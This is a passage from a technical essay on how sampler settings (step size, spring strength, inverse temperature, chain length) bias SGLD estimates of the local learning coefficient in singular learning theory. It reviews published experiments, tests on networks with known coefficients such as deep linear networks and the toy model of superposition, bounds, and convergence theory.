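Batch noise adds another error. If the batch gradient along a direction has variance s², each step receives extra noise of variance (εnβs/2)², which inflates the settled contribution by a factor of 1 + ε(nβ)²s²/4. For a related reason, Hoogland and colleagues sample at a higher temperature than the theory recommends, setting nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size. With the recommended β = 1/log n, a larger dataset means a larger nβ, which requires a smaller ε to keep the updates stable. The gradient term then becomes much larger than the injected noise,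 and the researcher needs bigger batches and longer chains.

Making nβ depend only on the batch size departs from the theorem behind the estimator, which allows β to be any constant multiple of 1/log n. β then falls as 1/n, and the sampled weights don't converge to the minimum however much data there is. As a result, the estimate describes the loss landscape at a fixed height above the minimum, roughly λ̂/(nβ).

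### A quartic direction

For the loss w⁴, the correct contribution is 1/4. If the spring, of strength γ, dominates the loss, w follows a Gaussian of variance 1/γ, the average of w⁴ is 3/γ², and the estimate is about 3nβ/γ². If the spring is weak, the estimate is about 0.25 − 0.085·γ/√(nβ). The estimate settles at 0.2497 when nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, but at 0.006 when nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. With those last settings, a loss of c·w⁴ would contribute at least half the correct value only if c exceeded 90.

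A strong spring therefore suppresses the contribution of the directions that distinguish λ from older measures of flatness. It also makes a network look more degenerate than it is, because a quartic direction that contributes almost nothing to the estimate can't be told apart from an unused weight.

Large steps are riskier when the loss is w⁴ than when it is quadratic. The gradient of w⁴ grows as the cube of w, so any chain that moves further than about 1/√(εnβ) from the minimum overshoots by more with each step. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) cites a theorem that this kind of sampler diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. In practice, chains often finish before they diverge.

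### What published settings can detect

We can apply the bowl formula to published experiments if we assume that the loss near w* is quadratic. Neural networks violate this assumption, and their curvatures are mostly unknown, but the formula can still give the curvature a direction would need to noticeably affect the estimate.

The table covers five experiments. Two are from Lau and colleagues, on deep linear networks with roughly 10 to 100 million weights and on ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR10. Two are from Hoogland and colleagues, on a language model with about 3 million weights and on their small transformer for linear regression. The last is from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which used a larger transformer on the same kind of regression task. The fourth column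 gives the curvature at which a direction contributes half of what it should, considering only the spring. The fifth gives the same threshold considering only the length of the chain. The larger of the two is the one that matters. The last column gives the curvature above which the chain diverges.

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Half weight: spring | Half weight: chain length | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
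| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | 72,400 | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.010 | 2,800 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.26 | 4,300 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.37 | 180 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 1.0 | 0.012 | 200 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 2,700 |

In the deep linear networks, the chains stayed near w* because they were short, and the spring pulling them back hardly mattered. They ran for 50,000 steps of size 0.00000002, and the estimates used only the last 5,000. In that time, a weight with no force acting on it would drift about 0.03 from its starting value, whereas the spring alone would eventually let it drift about 1. The estimates were still close to the known coefficients, which suggests that these networks had few directions in which the loss was nearly but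 not completely flat.

The ResNet18 settings also differed between experiments. Those in the table come from the experiments that varied the learning rate. For the experiments that varied weight decay, Lau and colleagues used smaller steps and shorter chains, which raises the threshold from 0.26 to about 1.6. Estimates from the two sets of experiments are therefore not comparable.

For the language model, the main limit on the estimate is the spring, the term of strength γ that pulls the chain back toward the trained weights. With γ = 100 and step size ε = 0.001, even a completely flat direction settles within a few dozen steps, so a chain of 200 steps is long enough. But the spring reduces how much shallow directions contribute. A direction needs a curvature of 4.6 to make half its full contribution, and much shallower directions contribute in proportion to their curvature. In that range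 the estimate is a flatness measure, equal to about 0.11 times the sum of the curvatures. The step size introduces an error in the opposite direction, and the two errors cancel at a curvature of about 25. The one-layer version of the model, with γ = 300 and ε = 0.003, has a narrower range of usable curvatures. A direction there needs a curvature of 13.8 to make half its full contribution, and chains diverge at curvatures above 48.

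The sampled networks' loss was also not very close to the trained network's. At nβ = 21.7, an estimate of 50 would mean that their loss averaged 2.3 higher. For comparison, guessing evenly among the model's 5,000 tokens would give a loss of 8.5.

The value of γ for this model is uncertain. Hoogland and colleagues give 100 in their text and 200 in their table. Their update formula also contains an extra factor of one half on the spring, which would make the effective value 50 if the code had it too. The threshold is 4.6 for γ = 100, 9.2 for 200 and 2.3 for 50. The most likely value is 100, because Lau and colleagues report it for the same architecture with the same step size and number of chains.

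Some evidence suggests that these estimates capture more than curvature. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimate for the smaller regression transformer kept rising during part of training while the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue fell. If the estimate measured only flatness, it would have fallen with the trace.

With the settings Carroll and colleagues use, the pull toward the starting point is negligible, so reducing γ further would achieve nothing. Their estimates are limited by the length of the chain, because they run 4,000 steps of size 0.00005 and discard the first 2,500. At that length, a direction needs a curvature of 0.14 to contribute half its full amount to the estimate and 0.48 to contribute nine-tenths. Doubling both the chain length and the number of discarded steps would halve both thresholds.

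### An underestimate mistaken for geometry

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient, λ, for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, fitted to 500 points. A polynomial's coefficients determine it uniquely, so the model is regular and λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Lakkapragada argues that restricting the inputs to an interval allows different coefficients to give the same function there, which would make the model singular.

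That explanation cannot be right, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical. The sampler's settings account for the shortfall much better. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, a high power of x is close to zero everywhere, so changing its coefficient hardly affects the loss. That direction should still add 1/2 to the learning coefficient because its curvature is positive, but the curvature is far too small for the sampler to detect. With squared error, evenly spread inputs, β = 1/log n and the reported γ of 1, the spring's threshold is 0.012. The curvature for the coefficient of x² is 0.025, and for x³ it is 0.0045. Summed over all directions, the estimate could not exceed about 1.5, whatever the degree, while the true learning coefficient for degree 1,000 is 500.5. A narrower interval lowers every curvature except that of the constant term, which reproduces the trend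 that Lakkapragada observed.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) varied only the sampler's settings on one small network trained to do modular addition. The estimate changed linearly with the logarithm of γ at every step size, and steps that were too small could leave it stuck near zero. The bowl formula predicts this linear relationship if the network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in γ then suppresses the same number of directions. Such a network has no range of γ in which the estimate is stable, so a sweep over γ can't identify a correct value.

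### Tuning in practice

Hoogland and colleagues recommend making the step size ε large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain, but small enough to keep the chain stable. Within that limit, the spring strength γ should be as small as possible without letting the chain escape to a better minimum, and the inverse temperature β should be as large as possible up to 1/log n. They search a grid of values for ε, εnβ/2 and εγ/2. The last two multiply the gradient and the spring term in each update, so they make it easy to locate instability. The chain diverges along a direction with loss curvature h when h·εnβ/2 + εγ/2 reaches 2.

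The main sweep used the final checkpoint, and the chosen settings were then tried on some earlier ones. Settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge at earlier checkpoints, where the loss may be steeper in some directions. Lau and colleagues warn that networks of different sizes need separate tuning. From their smallest deep linear network to their largest, they reduced the step size by a factor of 25 but increased the number of steps only fivefold.

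The main diagnostic is the loss trace, a plot of the batch loss at each step of the chain. When sampling works well, the loss rises from its value at w* and then fluctuates around a constant level. Lau and colleagues advise discarding all steps before the loss levels off, and caution that even a slight upward slope can mean a large underestimate. They discarded 90% of each chain in the deep linear and ResNet18 experiments.

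Hoogland and colleagues also plot the running estimate, which averages over all the steps so far and so settles more slowly than the loss itself. When a direction has reached 99.995% of its settled value (at εKt = 10), an average over the whole chain is still 10% too low.

Lau and colleagues choose the step size using the acceptance probability of MALA, a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step. They keep every step, but on perhaps one in twenty they calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted it. A low value indicates large numerical errors. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

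Their instructions for reaching that range appear to be reversed. They say to increase the step size when acceptance is below 0.9 and decrease it when acceptance is above 0.95, but larger steps cause larger errors and therefore lower acceptance. The printed acceptance formula also uses a different convention for ε, so anyone who copies it should set ε to half the SGLD step size.

The target range is fairly strict. If a thousand directions share the same high curvature, an acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to εK of about 0.11 and an inflation of about 3%. But acceptance only detects steps that are too large, so a chain that has barely moved along its shallow directions still has an acceptance close to 1.

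Carroll and colleagues looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes ε over which the estimate stays the same. Below that range the chain is too short, and above it the steps inflate the estimate. They chose the largest nβ that still gave a plateau, then the largest ε. This is a good test of ε, but it doesn't test γ. If γ is too large, the estimate settles quickly at a value that is too low and stays there over a wide range of step sizes.

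They also ran the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first 10% of the recorded steps with that of the last 50%, in units of the expected random error. Values beyond ±2 suggest that the chain has not settled, and most of theirs were far outside this range. They judged the test too sensitive to trivial trends, so they disregarded it and used the percentage difference between the two averages instead. This was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22.

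The estimate can be far too low even when the drift is a small percentage. Suppose the estimate drifts by 1% between those two parts of the chain because some very shallow directions are still growing steadily. Those directions then supply about 3% of the current estimate. If they have reached only 1% of their full contribution, the true value is about four times the estimate. The trace cannot rule this out, because it looks the same whether the drift is about to stop or would continue for a hundred times as long.

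Another check they used, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares separate chains. It works best when the chains start far apart, because agreement then shows that the starting points no longer affect the results. LLC chains all start at w*, so if they are too short, their estimates will all be too low by about the same amount and will agree closely.

### How runs fail

Hoogland and colleagues use traces to show the common failures. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If ε is too small, the estimate is still rising when the chain ends. If γ is too small, the chain can move to a better minimum, and the loss falls.

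An escape can make the estimate negative, which is easy to spot. A partial escape is harder to detect because it can lower the estimate without making it negative. Estimates can also be negative when w* is not at a minimum. In the bowl formula, a direction with negative curvature h makes a negative contribution as long as the spring is strong enough to hold the weights near w*, which requires γ > nβ|h|. With a weaker spring, the weights keep moving downhill, away from w*.

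Smaller steps, shorter chains and a stronger spring all keep the sampler closer to w*, but they also reduce the contribution of shallow directions. Lau and colleagues acknowledge both the risk of straying from w* and the risk of undercounting these directions. In difficult cases they suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain until the trace levels off, though their own language-model experiment used γ = 100. The spring's effect depends on γ/nβ, so a range for γ means little without a value for nβ. A γ of 1 is weak at nβ = 72,400 but quite strong at nβ = 1.

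In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once for each set of runs and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand, so the published results omit some failures. They report that such cases were rare and only widened the error bars. Removing estimates because they are negative still introduces a bias, since a milder case of the same problem gives a positive estimate, which stays in the data.

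### Settings that matter little

In tests on the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size had a negligible effect on the estimate over the range they tried, whether they measured the loss on the batch that produced the gradient or on a fresh one. The number of examples available to the sampler also made little difference beyond a certain point, but this result depends on their having fixed nβ separately. Under the standard rule, β = 1/log n, a larger dataset raises nβ and so changes which parameter directions affect the estimate.

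They also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so that every chain receives the same noise and, if the batch size is constant, the same batches. This makes the curve of estimates over training smoother without changing its overall shape. Resetting the seed is sensible for comparing checkpoints, but the curve is smoother partly because all the points share the same random error, which therefore does not show up as scatter.

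Similarly, agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule out bias. Lau and colleagues trained the language model ten times and got very similar estimates, which indicates that random noise is small. But all ten estimates used the same sampler settings and would share any bias those settings cause.

### How much freedom this leaves

Papers from 2025 and 2026 choose their settings in several ways. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), which uses the same sampler to measure how training examples affect one another, includes a toy experiment on a deep linear network, whose true coefficient is known. A first sweep on the same architecture and data found settings whose estimates matched that coefficient, which narrowed the range of γ. A second sweep then varied β, γ and ε for the measurement itself. This method checks the settings against a correct answer, but it works only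 where the true coefficient is known. Lakkapragada reports tuning for stability and lists ε, γ and the number of steps for each experiment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* specifies the spring by the variance σ² of the Gaussian around w*, so comparing its settings with other work requires the conversion γ = 1/σ².

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit procedure for choosing the settings in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, where they use the sampler to measure how a network responds to changes in its data. They sweep ε, nβ and γ over several checkpoints and reject settings if the loss trace has large spikes, does not level off or shows strong correlation between successive steps, or if separate chains level off at different values. They continue until one combination works at every selected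 checkpoint, then inspect the traces again after the full run. The final values were nβ = 50 and γ = 0.5 for one network, and nβ = 1,385 and γ = 1 for the other.

These criteria do not involve the quantity that the paper reports, which protects against choosing settings for the result they give. But Hitchcock and colleagues judged mostly by eye whether settings met the criteria, and several combinations may pass. They did not test how sensitive their results are to the choice of settings, and they left the best way of tuning and the robustness of their procedure to future work.

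The range of acceptable choices is wide. The two experiments on regression transformers in the table used the same kind of task and had four authors in common, yet γ was 67 in one and 0.01 in the other. Choosing settings that give stable chains also favours a strong spring and a low nβ, both of which push the estimate towards a measure of curvature.

Using the same sampler settings for every network prevents differences that come from the settings alone, but it does not guarantee that the estimates rank the networks correctly, because the same settings can suppress one network's estimate much more than another's. This weakens the usual defence of the estimates, which is that only relative values matter. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between networks in a shared context, with the same settings throughout. Carroll and colleagues likewise describe their settings as a compromise,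 chosen to allow fair comparison even though some checkpoints had not fully converged.

Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 20 and another has 300 directions of curvature 0.5, with all other directions flat. Their true coefficients are 50 and 150. The settings of the language-model experiment would give estimates of about 46 and 14, so the simpler network would appear more complex. The settings of Carroll and colleagues would give about 50 and 136. A sweep over γ and chain length on both networks would show that the ranking reverses under some settings. Carroll and colleagues publish sweeps for some training runs and checkpoints, but these vary ε and nβ and leave γ fixed.

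## Tests on models whose true value is known

Measuring the error of an estimate requires a network whose true coefficient is known. Few such networks exist because it is hard to find a resolution of singularities, the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem guarantees. Algorithms can find them, but the best proven bound on their running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that an analogous quantity, defined over the complex numbers, is easier to compute. Existing programs compute a certain polynomial from the loss, and the complex quantity is the negative of its largest root. The negative of the real coefficient is also a root, but it need not be the largest, and nobody knows how to tell which root it is.

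The known values therefore come from long derivations for one kind of model at a time, such as mixtures of distributions, Boltzmann machines, factor analysis and some networks with a single hidden layer. When Furman and Lau began their tests, the SGLD estimator had recovered true values only in toy models with two weights, and nobody had calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network. The closest models with a known λ were deep linear networks. Such a network computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of its layer matrices. Many different sets of layer matrices have the same product, which makes the loss landscape highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the coefficient of these networks for any depth and any layer widths.

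### Aoyagi's formula

Suppose the layers have widths H₀ (the input), H₁ and so on up to H_M (the output), and the true map has rank r, meaning that its outputs fill r dimensions. Each layer then has a surplus width Δⱼ = Hⱼ − r. Only the narrowest layers enter the formula. They form a set of ℓ + 1 layers, with surplus widths adding up to S, that meets these conditions:

- every layer in the set is narrower than every layer outside it;
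- S is at least ℓ times the largest surplus in the set;
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest surplus outside it.

With a standing for the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, the coefficient is

λ = r(H₀ + H_M − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½·(sum of ΔᵢΔⱼ over all pairs in the set)

The first term is half the number of parameters needed to describe a matrix of rank r. The rest comes from the surplus width.

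The smallest interesting case has an input, a hidden layer and an output, all of width 2. Its two 2×2 matrices contain 8 weights in total, and a regular model with 8 weights would have λ = 4. All three layers belong to the set, so ℓ = 2.

| Rank of the true map | Each Δ | S | a | The four terms | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4.5 + 6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 + 0.125 − 1.125 + 1.5 | 2 |
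| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 0 + 0 | 2 |

Counting directions confirms these values. The network applies a matrix B and then a matrix A. At rank 2, both matrices are invertible. The loss is quadratic in the four entries of AB and flat in the other four directions, so λ = 4/2. At rank 1, the two matrices can each have rank 1, and then the loss near the minimum behaves like three squares plus the square of a product of two weights. The three squares contribute 3/2 to λ and the product contributes 1/2, as in the case w₁²·w₂².

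At rank 0 the product of A and B must be zero, and λ depends on the ranks of the two matrices. If A and B both have rank 1, the nearby minima form a five-dimensional surface, the loss is quadratic in the remaining three directions, and λ = 3/2. If B is zero and A is invertible, the loss is quadratic in all four entries of B, and λ = 2. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest of the local values, 3/2. A perfectly accurate local estimate at a minimum where λ = 2 would therefore be a third higher than the formula's value.

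The coefficient falls as depth increases. If every layer is 100 wide and the true map is zero, the formula gives 3,750 for two weight matrices and 2,750 for ten, although the number of weights rises from 20,000 to 100,000. Lau and colleagues see the same trend when they apply the formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers.

### Networks of up to 100 million weights

Furman and Lau's tests, which Lau and colleagues also report, used random architectures in six size classes. For each run, they randomly chose the number of layers and the width of each, then filled the weight matrices with random numbers. With probability one half, they reduced a matrix to a random rank so that the true maps would not all have the highest possible rank. They used the resulting weights as w*. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's own outputs without noise.

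| Size class (weights) | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
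| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

They tuned the sampler once for each class, kept γ at 1 and the batch size at 500 throughout, and discarded the first 90% of every chain. In one set of runs, the sampler started from the true weights. In another, it started from the weights a network reached after 50,000 steps of gradient descent.

The estimates lie close to the theoretical values in every size class, from both starting points. Lau and colleagues plot the relative error for each class but don't summarise it in numbers, so they judge the estimator accurate from how the plots look. An error of 10 or 20% hardly shows on the main plot, which has logarithmic axes and covers networks whose sizes differ by a factor of 100,000. Later applications often compare checkpoints of one network, where the finding may be a difference of that size. Hitchcock and Hoogland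 later tested several samplers on the same kind of network, measuring the errors and how often the estimates put networks in the right order.

The results leave out runs whose chains diverged, and Lau and colleagues don't say how many there were. The table adds up to 545 runs, while the compute budget lists 600 including failures, which suggests that about one run in eleven was lost. Chains are most likely to diverge on the steepest landscapes, so the missing networks are probably not a random sample. A few of the remaining runs had a low average acceptance probability, which Lau and colleagues take as a warning that those estimates may be poor.

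They acknowledge that Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, whereas the sampler measures the local one at a randomly chosen minimum. They expect the two to be close but do not know that they are. The two are equal for networks in which every matrix has full rank, but they can differ when some matrices have reduced rank. Take two square matrices of width d, A invertible and B of rank r. Small changes to A and B can then vary all d² entries of the product AB independently, so the local coefficient is d²/2, which exceeds the global one by (d − r)²/8 when d − r is even. With d = 1,000 and r = 500, the local value is 500,000 and the formula gives 468,750. Compared with the formula, a correct estimate would look 6.7% too high, and an estimate that was 6% too low would look almost exact.

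The published recipe also seems to leave out a rescaling of the weights. It specifies entries with variance 1. In a stack of three matrices 1,000 wide, this would give a single weight in the first matrix a curvature of more than 30,000, even with the loss averaged over the outputs. Chains with the settings of the two largest classes diverge when the curvature exceeds about 2,800. The weights used in the test must have been smaller, and anyone repeating it would have to guess by how much.

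### Why this was an easy case

Labels without noise make the problem much easier than it is for a network trained on real data. The error on every example is zero at w*, so w* minimizes the loss on any batch and on the whole dataset. The good results at trained weights are therefore little evidence about the bias that comes from using the same data twice, which cannot arise here because there is no noise for training to fit. They do show that gradient descent got close enough to a minimum for the sampler to work.

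The random term in Watanabe's expansion nearly vanishes too. Without noise, the empirical loss near w* differs from the population loss only because it averages over a finite sample of inputs, and with enough examples the two have exactly the same λ. Batch noise also shrinks as the sampler approaches w*, because the gradients from every batch point towards the same set of minima. Since the network can represent the true function exactly, it meets the condition of relatively finite variance, which networks trained on real data may not.

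All the degeneracy in these networks comes from matrix multiplication, which produces completely flat directions and places where flat surfaces cross. The random networks have few of the almost flat directions that short chains and strong springs suppress. If no matrix has reduced rank, the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the others, so half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives λ exactly. A sampler can pass this part of the test without detecting anything that older measures miss.

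Furman and Lau also knew the true values while they were developing the method. Comparing their estimates with those values gave them strong feedback on their procedure, which they turned into the advice on step size and burn-in that others now follow. This is a sensible way to calibrate an estimator, but someone who tunes a sampler on a transformer has no such feedback, and usually works with a lower nβ, a stronger spring, or both. None of the tests used settings like those. Furman and Lau say that their result does not establish accuracy for nonlinear networks, and that the question can't be settled until mathematicians derive more true values.

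### Two checks without a true value

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on the small ReLU network described earlier to check that using batches does not harm the estimates, and the two samplers agreed. But the labels again had no noise, so there was little batch noise near w*, either in the gradients or in the losses that SGLD records. A fairer test would add noise to the labels or use a network that cannot fit them.

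Furman and Lau's other check used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. In a small network, they divided a layer's incoming weights and biases by α and multiplied its outgoing weights by α, for values of α spanning eight orders of magnitude. This rescaling does not change the true λ, and the estimate stayed constant within its statistical error.

Plain SGLD could not have done this. Dividing a weight by α multiplies the curvature in that direction by α², and the largest stable step shrinks by the same factor. Furman and Lau therefore added a fixed preconditioner and set its entries by hand from the known value of α. (They print α² for the incoming weights and 1/α² for the outgoing ones. With the rescaling as they define it, the two should be the other way round.)

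This makes the check weak evidence that the sampler converged. Suppose the rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor. The right preconditioner multiplies the gradient step by the square of that factor and the noise by the factor itself. In the original coordinates, the new random walk is the same as the old one, except for the pull of the spring. Identical walks give identical estimates whether or not they have converged, so a chain that was far too short would also have passed. The check does show that a good preconditioner removes the problem. In a real network, though, nobody knows the right preconditioner in advance, and the sampler has to estimate it as it runs.

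### A nonlinear network with known solutions

The toy model of superposition is a small nonlinear network used to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. Each input has c features, only one of which is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network maps the c numbers to fewer dimensions with a matrix W, maps them back with the transpose of W, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU. It is trained to reproduce its input. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied the version with two hidden dimensions, in which each feature corresponds to a point in the plane. They proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, and derived λ for several of them. The values for six features are as follows.

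| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored, its bias negative | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored, its bias positive | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The network has 12 weights in W and 6 biases, so λ would be 9 if the model were regular. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, which lowers λ by 1/2. In a pentagon with a negative sixth bias, the sixth output is always zero, so two weights and a bias can vary without changing the loss, which lowers λ by another 3/2.

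Chen and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling during training. The loss fell in steps, and the estimate jumped upwards at each step. This is the right direction, since the solutions with lower loss have equal or higher coefficients. They separately sampled from the Bayesian posterior and found that it switched between solutions as predicted from the theoretical values. That experiment supports the free-energy formula but doesn't test the SGLD estimate, because the prediction used the exact λ.

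This model covers some of what the deep linear tests leave out. It is nonlinear, and with six features and two hidden dimensions it cannot reproduce its input exactly, so the loss at the minimum isn't zero. It also tests resolution well, because the learning coefficient of the pentagon with a negative bias is 18% below the hexagon's, and an estimator with errors of that size could not tell them apart. The hexagon and the other pentagon should have the same coefficient although their losses are shaped differently, so any gap between their estimates would come from the sampler.

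The degeneracy is again mild, though. In all three cases the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, so λ is half the number of quadratic directions. Solutions with four features in a square are harder because they lie on a boundary where the ReLU makes the loss non-analytic, so the standard theory doesn't apply directly.

### Two weights and a very flat minimum

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used their exact algorithm to test the estimator on much stronger degeneracy. Their networks use the same 2×2 matrix, built from two parameters, at every layer, and each activation raises its input to a fixed power. The true function is zero, and so are both parameters at w*. They ran SGLD with γ = 1, a step size of 0.00001 and five chains of 10,000 steps. These are the results when the activation squares its input.

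| Layers | Exact λ | Estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The results were similar with third and fourth powers. Every estimate obtained was too low, and the chains produced no estimate in the three most extreme cases.

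The chains were too short, which explains much of the shortfall. A weight with no force acting on it drifts about 0.3 from its starting value in 10,000 steps of that size. With five layers, the loss along the shallowest direction grows as the 124th power of the distance, so it stays negligible until the distance is close to 1. The sampler therefore stayed in the flat region and recorded almost no rise in loss. Reaching the steep region would take about ten times as many steps. This is also consistent with the failed runs, since a loss this flat near its minimum rises so steeply farther out that a single step there can make the chain diverge.

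Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed choice of settings and note that the estimator is sensitive to them, so their results don't show that it must fail on these models. Without tuning, the estimates fall smoothly with depth, as the true values do, and a reader couldn't tell from the estimates alone that the last one is a quarter of what it should be. They also overstate the decline. From one layer to five, the true coefficient falls by a factor of 31 and the estimate by a factor of about 110.

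The exact method was also faster for shallow networks, taking a fraction of a second while sampling took over seven minutes, though the two ran on different hardware. However, it handles only two parameters and needs a loss that behaves like a polynomial near the minimum. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest using it on large networks by freezing all but two of the weights. Researchers could then check the sampler against a known answer inside the network they want to study. But the loss landscape over two weights is far simpler than that of the whole network, so a sampler that works on the two weights can still fail on the whole network.

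### Bounds

A bound can show that an estimate is wrong even when the exact value is unknown. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation such as tanh or swish. The bound applies when the network can represent the true function exactly and has more hidden units than it needs to do so.

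Kurumadani calculates the upper bound on λ by counting terms in the activation function's power series, starting with the lowest degree. The degrees of the counted terms can add up to no more than the number of weights going into the redundant units, and there can be no more terms than weights coming out of those units. Each counted term adds one half to the bound. For example, if a tanh network has one input, one output, nine hidden units and no biases, and the true function is zero, then all nine units are redundant and nine weights go into them. The series for tanh has terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first three degrees add up to 9, so λ is at most 3/2, compared with 9 for half the parameter count.

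With one input, the bound agrees with exact values that Aoyagi derived in 2009. It is therefore relevant to the essay about learning the zero function, whose network had one input and 128 hidden units. If those units were tanh without biases, they would cover eleven items and part of a twelfth, and λ would be at most about 5.65, compared with the essay's first value of 64. The large published tests did not include these one-input networks, which are an obvious next test for the sampler because they are nonlinear and have known coefficients at any width.

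With more inputs, the bound can be loose. For the linear network of width 2 and rank 0, it is 2, but the true value is 1.5. It also rules out only overestimates, which are less likely than underestimates.

The Hessian gives a lower bound. Suppose that d₁ of its d eigenvalues at a minimum are nonzero. Higher-order terms cannot cancel a quadratic one close to the minimum, so each of these directions contributes its full 1/2, and λ is at least d₁/2. There is an upper bound as well. In the other directions the loss grows at least as slowly as the fourth power, because a cubic term would make it fall on one side. A box with sides of about t^(1/2) in the d₁ steep directions and t^(1/4) in the rest therefore fits inside the low-loss region, up to a constant. Comparing volumes gives

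d₁/2 ≤ λ ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4

The upper bound is exact for the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, and the lower bound is exact if w₂ has no effect on the loss. In a large network, most of the eigenvalues are close to zero, so the upper bound is usually too high to be useful. With 3 million weights and 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues, the bounds are 5,000 and about 750,000.

The lower bound is more useful. It is difficult to decide which tiny eigenvalues are really zero, but counting only the clearly positive ones still gives a valid bound. In the earlier example of a network with 300 directions of curvature 0.5, this count would show that λ is at least 150, whereas the language-model settings would give an estimate of about 14.

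## Comparing samplers, and the missing proof that they converge

A proof that the sampler converges would cover every network that meets the proof's conditions, including those on which nobody has tested the estimator against a known coefficient. Mathematicians have proved many convergence theorems for Langevin samplers, but the standard ones exclude even the deep linear networks on which the LLC estimator does well.

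### What the theorems require

The finite steps of a Langevin sampler approximate a continuous random process whose long-run distribution is the target p(w), and convergence theorems give conditions under which the approximation stays close. Most assume that the gradient of log p(w) is Lipschitz, meaning that moving a distance x changes the gradient by at most a fixed multiple of x. According to *On the Convergence of Langevin Monte Carlo*, this smoothness is enough for fast convergence if the influence of the continuous process's starting point also decays exponentially. The number of steps is then roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the tolerated error. Theorems written specifically for SGLD use a different condition, but it also limits how fast the gradient can grow, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, and both conditions allow at most linear growth.

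Deep linear networks exceed this limit. In a network with M weight matrices, each output is a sum of products of M weights, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree 2M and its gradient has degree 2M − 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that, for randomly drawn inputs, the highest-degree terms do not cancel, with probability one. The theorems therefore apply only when M = 1, which is ordinary linear regression and has no degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for other networks with degenerate losses.

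Linear networks are ruled out because their loss becomes too steep far from the minimum, which has no bearing on λ. A degenerate minimum does not by itself prevent the gradient from being Lipschitz. For example, the loss w⁴/(1 + w²) behaves like w⁴ near zero, so λ = 1/4, but it behaves like w² far away and its gradient is Lipschitz.

### How a chain escapes

Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed in 1996 that the full-gradient version of the sampler fails to converge for a class of polynomial losses with degenerate minima. In *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (2009), Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden studied the step rule that Langevin samplers use. They proved that its average error at a fixed time goes to infinity as the steps get smaller, for a large class of processes with faster than linear growth.

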